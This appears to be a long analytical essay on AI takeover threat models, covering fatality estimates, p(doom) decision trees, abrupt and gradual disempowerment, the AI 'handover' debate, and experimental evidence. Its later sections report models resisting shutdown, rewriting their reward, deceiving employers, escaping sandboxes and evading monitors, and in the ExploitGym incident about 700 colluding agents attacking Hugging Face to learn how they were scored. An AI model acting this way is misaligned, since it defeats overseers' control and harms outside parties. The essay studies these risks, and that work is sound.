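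In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, readers attacked the idea that an AI with slight concern for humans would spend a small share of its resources on them. Someone who values a peach at five dollars and an apple at five cents just buys peaches, rather than spending one per cent of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, a billionth of everything within an AI's reach could be an entire galaxy, and an AI that slightly preferred humans to no humans might prefer the galaxy to humans by a wide margin.

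Greenblatt replied that the relevant kind of concern is a willingness to give up a little in the decisions a system actually faces. People often behave this way. Even fairly utilitarian people probably would not kill a planet of aliens for their materials if sparing them meant giving up almost nothing. The example shows that minds can care in this way, but it comes from one species with an unusual history. The objection therefore succeeds in part. How a system cares about humans matters as well as how much, and nobody knows which form an AI system's concern would take.

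One sceptic put the total chance that a system would care enough about humans to spare them at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, arguing that training good enough to make it care would probably have prevented the takeover. This argument is convincing only if alignment either works or fails completely. Carlsmith notes that developers might remove a system's most egregious tendencies, such as directly harming people, without removing its tendency to seek power in other ways. Such a system could take over mostly by peaceful means, such as selling useful services, and then be somewhat reluctant to kill its former customers.

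A separate argument concerned deaths during the takeover. Greenblatt pointed out that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless. Several readers answered that coup leaders want a population to rule, and an AI would not need one. An earlier post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, asks why anyone would "leave clever antagonists at your rear". Greenblatt countered that mass killing is unpredictable and could provoke a stronger response, while a system that gained power slowly might never benefit from killing anyone.

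The risk of deliberate killing depends largely on how far ahead of humanity the system is. If it is only slightly stronger, a counter-attack would be a serious threat, but it may still need people to run its power stations. If it is overwhelmingly stronger, humans pose little threat to it. The risk would be highest between these stages, when robots could replace human workers but humans could still do the system serious harm. The risk from industrial expansion is not limited to that period, and a stronger system would expand faster.

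After the discussion, Greenblatt raised the estimated chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to about 35 per cent. A participant in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* thought the chance of billions of deaths in a takeover was nearer to 50 per cent than to 99. A later response to Greenblatt put expected deaths at about 89 per cent, partly because a misaligned system might not calmly weigh what it would lose by sparing people. An unexpected discovery could disrupt its goals and lead it to kill people even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests.

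All of these numbers are guesses. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and does not think moderate disagreements about them should change what anyone does, since a takeover that everyone survived would still disempower humanity and probably make the future much worse. The reasoning is useful even without the numbers, because it shows that whether a takeover leads to extinction depends on a few fairly specific factors, such as how patient the system is and whether it has rivals.

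### Could a takeover turn out well?

Carlsmith's last premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, concerns systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. It does not cover a takeover by an AI that shares our goals.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give that case a branch of its own. They use "takeover" broadly, for any situation in which AI makes the most important decisions and humans cannot interfere, even if people handed over the decisions willingly. Their decision tree asks four questions in turn:

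1. Does AI arrive that can do every economically valuable task better than humans? The probability is *p*₁.
2. If so, does it take over? The probability is *p*₂.
3. If it does, are its goals misaligned with human flourishing? The probability is *p*₃.
4. If its goals start out well aligned, is it unable to correct them when circumstances change? The probability is *p*₄.

Doom, which for Growiec and Prettner means extinction or permanent disempowerment, can come from bad goals at the start or from good goals that later go wrong:

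P(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

Growiec and Prettner set all four probabilities to one half, only as an illustration. The first term is then 12.5 per cent and the second 6.25 per cent, for a total of about 19 per cent. The remaining kind of takeover, by an AI with good goals that it can correct, also has a probability of 6.25 per cent. They call it "cornucopia" and consider it the best outcome on the tree, because they think human decision-making would otherwise hold back growth.

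They still worry about it, and the ways they think a takeover could fail show how little room there is for error. An AI might pursue human consumption but leave out something people need, such as fresh water. The omission might do no harm for decades, until a new technology made it cheaper to supply everything else without the missing item. The AI might instead count something lethal as a benefit, such as a new drug that makes people blissful. Rapid growth might have side effects that slowly raise the risk of extinction, and an AI with fixed goals might never spend anything on reducing them. Or the AI might stop working one day, after people had forgotten how to live without it.

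Even an AI designed to promote human welfare would need a rule for combining the welfare of different people. If it maximised the total, it might create an enormous population whose lives were barely worth living. If it maximised the average, it would have a reason to keep the population small, and Growiec and Prettner say its methods could range from birth control to killing. If it maximised only the welfare of the worst-off person, it would redistribute until everyone had the same. Each of these rules is a respectable theory of social welfare, but many people would hate to live under an all-powerful government that applied any one of them literally.

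Calling cornucopia a success is also problematic. Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible, and by their definition humans cannot interfere afterwards. That looks very much like the permanent disempowerment that Sienicki and Sienicki count as an existential outcome, and that Growiec and Prettner themselves include under doom. The word "corrigible" is misleading here because it often describes a system that lets people correct it, while the AI in cornucopia corrects itself. If people could still overrule the AI, they would not have lost power for good, and "takeover" would be an odd term. Otherwise, cornucopia is a takeover by a kind AI, and whether that is a catastrophe depends, as before, on how much self-government matters.

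Even someone who cares only about welfare has a reason to want people to keep some control. Most of the failures Growiec and Prettner describe would begin as mistakes that somebody might notice, such as a shortage of fresh water or a pollutant that turns out to be poisonous. If people could still change the AI's goals, they would have a chance to correct these mistakes.

Carlsmith's premise is therefore plausible for the cases it is meant to cover, but it isn't true by definition. If AI systems left humans only the Earth, as in Bales's example, people who think humanity's potential lies mostly in space would consider that outcome a catastrophe, while people who care mainly about those now alive might be relieved.

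### Recovery

Disasters end differently depending on whether people can recover from them. Sienicki and Sienicki bring this into their formula for the total risk by letting *Q* be the probability of avoiding all three endpoints if a civilisation-scale catastrophe *C* happens. With *E* again standing for an existential outcome, the formula becomes

P(*E*) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(*E* without *C*).

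The first term is now the chance of a catastrophe times the chance that recovery then fails. The formula doesn't assume that any of the events in it are independent. It holds whatever their causes are, so it is not evidence about those causes.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent, the chance of recovery (avoiding every permanent endpoint afterwards) is 80 per cent, and the chance of an existential outcome without a catastrophe is 3 per cent. The total existential risk is then 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.03, or 5 per cent. It would fall to 4 per cent if the chance of a catastrophe were halved, or if the chance of recovery rose to 90 per cent, for example through food stores and power stations that people can run by hand. Neither change would reduce the 3 per cent, which is the larger share of the original total in this example.

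*Q* is easy to get wrong because it counts only outcomes in which people survive and keep or regain both a working civilisation and a say in its future. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that out of 100 catastrophes 5 end in extinction, 10 in irreversible collapse and 15 in permanent disempowerment, with each group containing the one before it. Then 85 of the 100 avoid all three, so *Q* is 0.85. Multiplying 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, as if the endpoints were independent, would wrongly give about 0.73.

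*Q* can also fall when outcomes improve. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 possible futures contain a catastrophe, and that people recover in 80 of those 100. A new safety measure prevents 60 of the recoverable catastrophes and 5 of the others, and those 65 futures then go well. People recover from 20 of the remaining 35 catastrophes, so *Q*, the chance of recovery, has dropped from 80 to 57 per cent, even though the number of futures that end in permanent loss has fallen from 20 to 15.

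The formula also helps clarify the dispute about RAND's study. RAND mostly examined the first term, asking whether a huge disaster would leave survivors. Its critics worried about a takeover that might kill few people at first. If *C* means mass death or the breakdown of society, a fairly bloodless takeover belongs in the second term, even if the AI kills everyone slowly a century later.

Recovering from a takeover would also differ from recovering from a war or a plague. Plague survivors have to rebuild with fewer people and less equipment, whereas an AI in control might actively try to stop people from rebuilding. If it did, seed banks and shelters would do little to help people regain control, and hand-run power stations would help only if the AI let people use them.

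## Abrupt and gradual routes

Whether people could regain power would also depend on how they lost it. If an AI system overpowered them in a week, they would at least know it had happened, whereas if they lost influence over forty years while getting richer, they might still be arguing about whether anything was wrong when it became too late to act.

A 2021 taxonomy posted on an online forum for alignment researchers classified seven AI takeover scenarios that were prominent at the time. It defined a takeover broadly, as any situation in which AI systems with goals that are undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. This definition includes gradual losses of human control because it does not require anyone to seize power.

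### Seven stories

The taxonomy classifies scenarios by whether AI capabilities jump suddenly or improve step by step, whether one system or many end up in charge, and what kind of misalignment is the cause. *Outer* misalignment means developers rewarded the wrong thing, as with the boat that circled for points. *Inner* misalignment means the system learned a different goal from the one they rewarded, as with the maze-runner that looked for green arrows.

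| Story | Capabilities | In charge | Misalignment | How humans lose power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Jump | One system | Outer or inner | A system becomes superintelligent before anyone can respond |
| Flash economy | Jump | Several | Outer | Systems run whole industries, and people come to depend on them |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Step by step | Many | Outer | Systems pursue measurable targets that drift away from what people want |
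| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Step by step | Many | Outer | Systems make the world look good to their overseers instead of making it good |
| Production web | Step by step | Many | Outer | Systems maximise production, whether or not people approve |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Step by step | Many | Inner | Systems that learned to seek influence take power |
| Soft takeoff to a decisive advantage | Step by step | One | Varies | One project turns a modest lead into dominance |

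In the brain-in-a-box scenario, catastrophe results almost entirely from the gap in capability between one AI system and everyone else. The rest of the world looks much as it does today, and once the system has improved itself far enough, nobody can stop it.

Scenarios with slower progress also need to explain why people keep using systems that some of them recognize as dangerous. The explanation is usually competition. In part 1 of "What failure looks like", by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, police forces use AI trained to reduce reported crime. A system can do that by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it, and the difference matters more as the system gets better at both. The loss of control in this scenario is gradual, and there is no single moment when it becomes irreversible.

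"Flash economy", by Andrew Critch, describes a fast route to catastrophe that still relies on people becoming dependent on AI. Several systems become superintelligent within months and agree to divide up the Earth and the space above it. In the first year, many people get free housing and food. By the second year they can't manage without the machine economy, and its factories are too well defended for anyone to shut down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen then gradually run out, because the machines don't need them.

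Slow progress doesn't rule out a sudden seizure of power. Systems that improved gradually for years could behave well only until they were strong enough to win. Slow progress also doesn't guarantee that many systems will share power. Suppose AI speeds up research so much that a year's lead is worth what a century's lead is worth today. A project one year ahead might then be able to dominate the world, but if AI sped up everything equally, including rivals' ability to catch up, getting a year ahead would be as hard as getting a century ahead is now. The difficulty would probably fall between that of gaining a year's lead and a century's lead today, because new ideas spread through human institutions that AI may speed up less than research. Faster progress would then favour a single winner, though nobody knows by how much.

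The taxonomy's figures come from Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett's survey of leading researchers in AI safety and governance. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among possible causes. On average, they gave 16 per cent to a brain-in-a-box superintelligence, 18 per cent to part 1 of Christiano's story and 16 per cent to part 2. Together these three got about 49 per cent (the rounded figures add up to 50). War and misuse got 26 per cent, and everything else got 25 per cent.

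These researchers considered slow drift towards bad targets about as likely a cause of catastrophe as a sudden superintelligence, and gave about a quarter of the probability to disasters other than takeovers. Their answers predate ChatGPT and are now mainly of historical interest. They also don't measure how likely a catastrophe is, since someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could divide it up the same way as someone who thought it nearly certain.

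### With and without a decisive advantage

A related project from the same period modelled the risks from transformative AI as a network of connected hypotheses, with two main states just before the catastrophe. In one, a misaligned AI project gains a decisive strategic advantage. In the other, nobody gains one, but AI systems gradually acquire influence until humans can no longer steer civilisation. The modellers called this second state "loss of control", a term that also has other meanings.

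A project can gain a decisive advantage only if governments and rivals fail to stop it. A "project" here includes the people who direct the AI, so this state also covers obedient AI directed by people who would ruin the future. The modellers assumed that a project would need at most half of the world economy, because anyone who produced that much would already have taken over most of the world without using force. A much smaller lead might be enough. Hitler took over Germany mostly by manipulating its political system, without first becoming richer than everyone else there, and Napoleon built up the Grande Armée while he was conquering Europe.

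The state without a decisive advantage comes in three versions:

- **Slow-rolling catastrophe.** Misaligned systems pursue poor substitutes for what people want, and civilisation goes irreversibly off course.
- **Correlated automation failure.** Many misaligned systems seek influence and between them take power from humans.
- **Extreme competition.** AI systems do what their users want, but the users compete so fiercely that they destroy most of what they value.

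Slow-rolling catastrophe and correlated automation failure probably require society to depend on AI, since otherwise people could shut the AI systems down. Extreme competition requires neither dependence nor misalignment, so aligning every AI system would not prevent it.

The modellers admit that they drew the boundaries between these outcomes too sharply and ignored the possibility of recovering from a temporary loss. They also chose not to model the catastrophe itself. They treat both states as points from which catastrophe is very likely, without modelling how lost power leads to lasting harm.

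A balance among many AI systems might not last. *Paths to failure* (O'Connell, von Wendt and colleagues, 2023) proposes a "singleton attractor hypothesis", under which all the routes eventually lead to a single dominant AI. Humans with different skills benefit from cooperating, but a system whose intelligence could grow without limit could learn anything its rivals knew, and would have no reason to share power with them. A government that ruled the world with AI would also be unstable. Its leaders would rely on the AI more and more until they were figureheads, which the paper calls "takeover from within".

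Takeover from within is plausible, because it requires only that leaders keep accepting good advice until they can no longer judge it. The case for a single winner is weaker, because it assumes that the leading system's advantage keeps growing and that weaker systems neither copy its improvements nor combine against it. The hypothesis is a good reason not to count on a balance of power lasting forever, but it doesn't show that every gradual route ends in the classic takeover.

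### Damage that builds up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls brain-in-a-box catastrophes *decisive* and contrasts them with an *accumulative* hypothesis, in which AI causes a series of smaller disruptions that wear down society's ability to absorb shocks, until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. The build-up is gradual, but the collapse itself may be sudden.

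Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake videos and articles are so common that rational public debate is nearly impossible. Criminals have turned household devices into networks for attacking infrastructure, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People who no longer trust any source of information cannot agree on what to do, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

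None of the AI systems in this story needs to have misaligned goals. Criminals and governments misuse systems that obey them, companies automate because it is profitable, and trading programs interact in ways nobody planned.

The hard part is showing that the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected. Covid-19, for example, began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains how a collapse could become global, but economies survived Covid. For a collapse to be permanent, something else would have to keep the survivors from ever rebuilding.

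The story's trigger, an attack that blacks out three continents, would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier erosion contributes. Kasirzadeh wants regulators to watch for critical thresholds, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. That is sensible, but nobody yet knows where the thresholds are.

Bales explains in more detail how separate harms could add up to something worse. The *polycrisis* model makes three claims:

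- **HARMS.** AI will cause several different kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment.
- **INTERACTION.** Together, these will do much more damage than they would have done separately.
- **CATASTROPHE.** The total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

If *H* is the amount of harm, and *a* and *b* are two causes of it, INTERACTION means that

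*H*(*a* and *b* together) is much greater than *H*(*a* alone) + *H*(*b* alone).

A hospital with 100 spare beds could take 80 extra patients from an epidemic, or 80 from a nearby hospital closed by a cyberattack. If both happened in the same week, 60 people would have no bed.

Bales thinks AI could use up society's spare capacity in a similar way. Inequality and unemployment could lead to unrest that weakens the state. Frequent attacks could exhaust the institutions that respond to them. Rich people, who can pay for private hospitals and gated communities, might not notice how bad things had become. Disinformation would make it harder for everyone else to agree on the problem.

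The model begins by assuming away most of what the decisive scenarios need. No single actor dominates the world, change is slow enough for humans to follow, and no AI agent has insatiable goals. Bales then describes three ways in which a polycrisis could still end in existential catastrophe, and allows these assumptions to fail along the way:

- **Extreme power concentration.** A few people, companies or countries gain enormous power and use it to keep control. Their AI systems can be perfectly obedient.
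- **Systemic control loss.** Groups that delegate decisions to AI outcompete groups that don't, until AI systems make most of the important decisions. The systems may serve narrow interests or chase crude targets such as GDP, but they don't need to seek power. The loss lasts because any group that stopped delegating would fall behind.
- **Takeover.** Misaligned systems seize power from a society that is too weak and divided to resist.

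The takeover path shows how a gradual route can turn into an abrupt one. If AI systems already ran most of a country's government and army, they would need less skill to seize the rest. Trying would also be less risky, so even systems with a fairly mild interest in power might attempt it.

Bales deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong and mostly sets aside interactions that reduce harm. For example, a dramatic accident might lead to strict regulation that prevents other harms. The model therefore doesn't show that a polycrisis is likely.

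### When institutions stop needing people

In the accumulative and polycrisis models, things visibly go wrong. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose power while everything seems to be going well.

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why institutions serve people at all. Part of the answer is that people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. They think institutions' need for people may matter even more. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a tyrant needs guards, who might refuse an order. If AI did all this work better and more cheaply, institutions would have much less reason to look after humans.

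In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and for over a century about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to labour. Automation would reduce labour's share, leaving workers with less to spend as consumers. Companies that insisted on close human supervision would lose to companies that didn't. Wages could be a misleading early sign, because in one simplified model they rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

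In the past, cultural ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities. That limit would no longer apply if AI systems could create and spread ideas without people. A small early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies could slip into the same persona after a few lines of prompting.

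Governments funded by oil depend less on taxing their citizens, and often answer to them less as a result. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might be in the same position, and might also have automated police that obeyed every order. Oil money doesn't always have this effect, since Norway has a great deal of it and is still a democracy. But Norway was a democracy before it found the oil, so a lot may depend on how strong a country's institutions are when the money arrives.

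These three systems might not correct each other. For example, if the state taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them. This would shift the problem from the economy to the government. The companies could also spend their growing wealth on lobbying.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people are comfortable, perhaps rich, but have a shrinking share of influence. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Either could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its users asked, so this is mostly a passive loss of control.

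The loss would be permanent because people would have no leverage left. Strikes would achieve nothing if nobody needed the strikers' labor, and an automated army could put down a revolt. Societies that failed to feed their people have eventually collapsed, but a fully automated society might survive even if its people starved.

### Would every human lose?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, accepts much of this argument but disputes its conclusion. If wages disappeared, income would go to the owners of capital, who are humans. Even if AI systems earned wages, they could multiply so quickly that competition would push those wages down to subsistence, and governments could tax whatever was left. The owners would still shape culture through what they chose to buy.

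The heads of the leading states and AI companies would be especially hard to disempower. If alignment worked, they could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to agree on a response. On this view, the gradual route either depends on misaligned AI or ends with a few humans holding nearly all the power. The notes include a guess that a scenario in which every human loses power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment.

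This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would be disempowered, because Kulveit and colleagues don't explain in much detail how the last few owners would lose power. Even if those owners kept power, everyone else could still lose it, and a permanent dictatorship by a handful of humans could still be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition.

Another doubt raised in the notes is whether AI could stay slightly misaligned for decades. Millions of AI systems could be working on alignment during that time, and they would probably fix the remaining flaws if they were reasonably well aligned. If they were badly misaligned, they might sabotage the work, and the danger would be the familiar one of power-seeking AI.

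But people might not want the flaws fixed. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* tells a story about this, which its author found more convincing than expected. In it, about twenty companies build advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt it for customers, who prefer systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks. A technical solution exists, but hardly anyone buys it. The people who insist on truthful AI start fewer companies and use AI less, so their share of the economy shrinks.

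### Time to respond

Gradual disempowerment would give people time to respond. They will understand the problem much better once it begins, they may have powerful AI to help them, and if everyone is losing power, everyone has a reason to act. A sudden takeover would not give them that time, so one could reasonably work on preventing takeovers now and leave gradual disempowerment for later.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would have to respond through the same institutions they were losing control of. Bales adds that the people best placed to act may be benefiting from the situation. Quick fixes could also hide the problem by making visible failures rarer.

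People will know more later but may be less able to act. For example, workers who can win a reform only by striking have to win it while employers still need them. Postponing the work is therefore reasonable only if someone tracks how much leverage people still have. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) reports that Benjamin Boudreaux and Alvin Moon have modelled how AI could erode human agency over time and what people could do to stay in control.

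### Handing over on purpose

Another objection is that losing control might be good. Humans are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might look after their interests better than they do. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* compares keeping humans in charge of such a world to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. The comparison leaves out the reason most people accept parents' authority, which is that children grow up and get to decide for themselves.

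In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether humanity should hand authority to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this was safe. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less, if at all, once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also defended human agency.

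Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had responded by calling it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Amodei said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that the report had confused AI governing society with AI completing a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios, which had published Mills's article, stood by it.

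Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. But Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought that Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders reasonably suggested support for a handover.

Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) defines *AI handoff* as the process by which humans hand over significant decision-making power to AI systems, whereas in a takeover the systems seize that power. Better alignment makes a takeover less likely, but it could make a handoff more likely, because people are more willing to rely on systems that behave well.

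Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is clear for a single car but much less clear in the gradual routes, where nobody asks an AI to govern. A company lets AI choose its suppliers, a minister lets it draft a bill, and a court lets it summarise the evidence. Each is a task, but together they could amount to most of the work of running a country. Amodei does accept some limits on automating tasks. According to Castro, he said deployment might need to slow or stop if it threatened severe job disruption, or if AI was helping to build its successors without adequate human supervision.

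Whether people can take the decisions back matters more, as it does for a patient who trusts a surgeon. If cars drove themselves for fifty years, hardly anyone would know how to drive, but a country could train drivers again. If AI systems ran the army, the courts and the companies that built AI, people might vote to take back control and find that nobody could enforce the result.

It is also unclear how voluntary a handover would be. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will replace humans as the driving force behind society. He said that people share this view because it seems inevitable, not because they think it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule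 humanity permanently. He did not want this, but he preferred it to everyone dying. Someone who agrees to a handover to avoid a worse outcome has consented only in a weak sense.

Mowshowitz argues that AI companies reject handover without having an alternative. Apart from not building superintelligent AI, every alternative Mowshowitz knows of is either worse or likely to collapse. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes monitoring AI systems closely and keeping aligned ones far enough ahead that misaligned ones never become powerful enough to endanger the world. This would require a limit on how fast AI improves, and Barak does not know a good way to set one. The limit would also have to withstand the competition that drives the gradual routes, since any company or country that ignored it would pull ahead.

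## What experiments and incidents show about each link

The gradual routes unfold over decades across whole societies, so nobody can reproduce them in a laboratory. The abrupt routes depend on narrower claims about what AI systems can do and tend to do, and researchers have tested some of these. In the summer of 2026, AI companies also disclosed that their agents had broken into real organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. Nearly all of this evidence concerns the first few links, from having unintended goals to gaining limited power.

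### Nineteen studies of eight properties

Uuk and colleagues conducted the most systematic review of the experiments. They collected accounts of how power-seeking AI could escape human control and used them to identify eight properties such a system would need. They then chose 19 studies that tested for these properties. Some studies tested for more than one, so there were 25 assessments in all.

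Three of the authors independently scored each assessment on three kinds of validity, and the majority decided:

- **Construct validity** is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A model that seems to recognise a test may only have memorised the questions during training.
- **Content validity** is whether a test covers the whole property. A ten-minute debate with a stranger leaves out most of the ways of persuading someone.
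- **External validity** is whether the result would carry over to real use.

The possible scores were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient". A single "insufficient" made a result speculative. If most scores were "proceed with caution", the property counted as weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on whether the result was evidence for or against it. If most were "reasonable", it counted as highly plausible or implausible. The table groups the verdicts by the link they bear on most.

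| Link | Property | For | Against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning toward goals | Agency: making and carrying out plans | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Unintended goals | Goal misgeneralisation: learning a wrong goal that fits the training | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Unintended goals | Reward hacking: exploiting a badly chosen reward | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| A reason to seek power | Self-preservation: resisting shutdown | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
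| Capability | Persuasion | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Access | Autonomous replication: copying itself and keeping the copies running | 1 | 1 | Speculative |
| Failed detection | Situational awareness: knowing what it is and whether this is a test | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible |
| Failed detection | Strategic deception | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues call loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible", because no property earned a stronger verdict. This verdict grades the evidence and is not a probability, so the actual risk could be high or low. Of the 25 assessments, 20 pointed towards the dangerous property in question. The verdicts are weak mainly because the tests were artificial, and none of them earned a "reasonable" score for external validity.

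Two of the experiments show what the reviewers were worried about. Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that became easier and easier to cheat at. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in less than 1 per cent of trials, but further training did not eliminate it. However, no developer would deliberately train a product that way. Lynch and colleagues put 16 models in scenarios where they faced being shut down, and found that models would take harmful actions to prevent it. But the scenarios made harm the only way for a model to keep its goal, so the models may have been treating the scenario as a puzzle to solve.

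The verdicts also depend on how strict the raters are. Under stricter standards, only strategic deception would still be rated weakly plausible. Under more generous ones, agency and strategic deception would become highly plausible, and situational awareness would move from weakly implausible to weakly plausible. Uuk and colleagues also chose studies partly for how influential they were, which probably favoured dramatic results.

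A more serious limitation is that the review covers only models released up to mid-2025. Evidence that models lack an ability may be out of date within months as better models arrive, while evidence that they have one usually remains relevant. This is a problem for the best-designed study in the review, which found that models lacked situational awareness.

The review also leaves out how the properties combine. A model that could both deceive people and tell when they were watching could be much more dangerous than you would expect from its separate scores. Without the second ability it would often get caught, and if it never deceived anyone it would be harmless. Uuk and colleagues did not try to calculate this combined effect, because nobody has a tested theory of how the properties interact.

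### Do models protect their own goals?

*AM-BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of the artificiality of earlier tests. It simulates 35 ordinary office jobs in seven industries, including finance, healthcare and law. While working through its inbox, the agent comes across a threat to one of the classic instrumental goals, such as a plan to shut it down or cut its access to data. It also finds an opportunity to counter the threat, for example by deceiving its employer. The instructions don't point out the threat or the opportunity, and there is no artificial deadline.

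Zhang and colleagues ran ten models through every scenario 25 times. Misbehaviour rates differed by up to 62 percentage points between models. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved most, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly ever did. The result supports treating instrumental convergence as a tendency that training can weaken, because the leading models should have behaved more alike if every capable agent defended its instrumental goals regardless of training.

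Good behaviour under threat of replacement doesn't show that Claude Sonnet 4.6 is safe, because a model may still break rules when it can't finish its work. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Anthropic gave eight of its own models programming tasks with an incentive to break out of a *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to isolate a program. Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70 per cent of runs, more often than any of the others.

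### Motive, capability and evasion together

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, address how factors combine, a question Uuk and colleagues left open. They borrow from criminology the idea that harmful conduct requires motivation, ability and weak control together. For AI, they call the three factors misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion.

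They divide these into 13 aspects and measure them with 29 tasks. Motive includes self-preservation, power-seeking, flattery and a preference for AI's interests over those of humans. Capability covers working autonomously, hacking, and knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction. Evasion ranges from noticing that someone is watching to deceiving the watcher or interfering with controls. The overall score is a product:

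loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion.

A model that scored 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 would get 0.12, the product of the three. If any score were zero, the product would be zero too, reflecting the idea that a malicious but incompetent system is not much of a threat.

To test whether the score predicts failure, Huang and colleagues built 20 longer simulated scenarios with 20 variations of each, or 400 cases. A model failed a case only if it achieved the harmful aim and a second AI that read the record afterwards did not notice. Across 13 models, the correlation between score and failure rate was 0.84, so the score accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation between models. For individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation.

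The scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, but a score of 0.17 does not mean that a model has a 17 per cent chance of escaping human control. The differences between models are more informative. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were about equally capable, but Gemini failed more often because it was more likely to act against monitoring. When three Qwen models reasoned step by step before answering, their motive scores were 18 to 33 per cent higher than when they answered directly.

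Models were generally good at recognising their situation, averaging 0.71, but were much less likely to act on that knowledge, averaging 0.21 for sabotage and 0.18 for hiding their abilities. The high score for situational awareness conflicts with the earlier review's verdict of "weakly implausible". The tests differed, but Huang and colleagues also included newer models, so the earlier negative finding is probably out of date.

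The correlation of 0.84 is less impressive than it looks because each long scenario combines one motive, one capability and one form of evasion from the same list that produced the score. The study therefore shows that short tests predict behaviour in longer tests built from the same elements. In some of the published examples, the instructions also encourage the harmful act, so a failure could reflect obedience as much as a bad motive. The score also leaves out most factors outside the model, such as how much access people give it and how they respond when something goes wrong.

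The framework helped to reduce failures, meaning cases that ended in undetected harm. Huang and colleagues retrained one model against the motives on which it had scored worst, and its failure rate fell from 32 to 25 per cent with almost no loss of general ability. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect brought the rate down to 22 per cent.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its agents could hack by giving tens of thousands of them exercises from a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program using one specified weakness, and was supposed to work alone. The benchmark's designers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs could not be broken into that way, so many agents had been given an impossible task.

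Some of the agents looked for ways to cheat, noticed signs of other agents and set up a shared message board. The evaluation organisation METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored.

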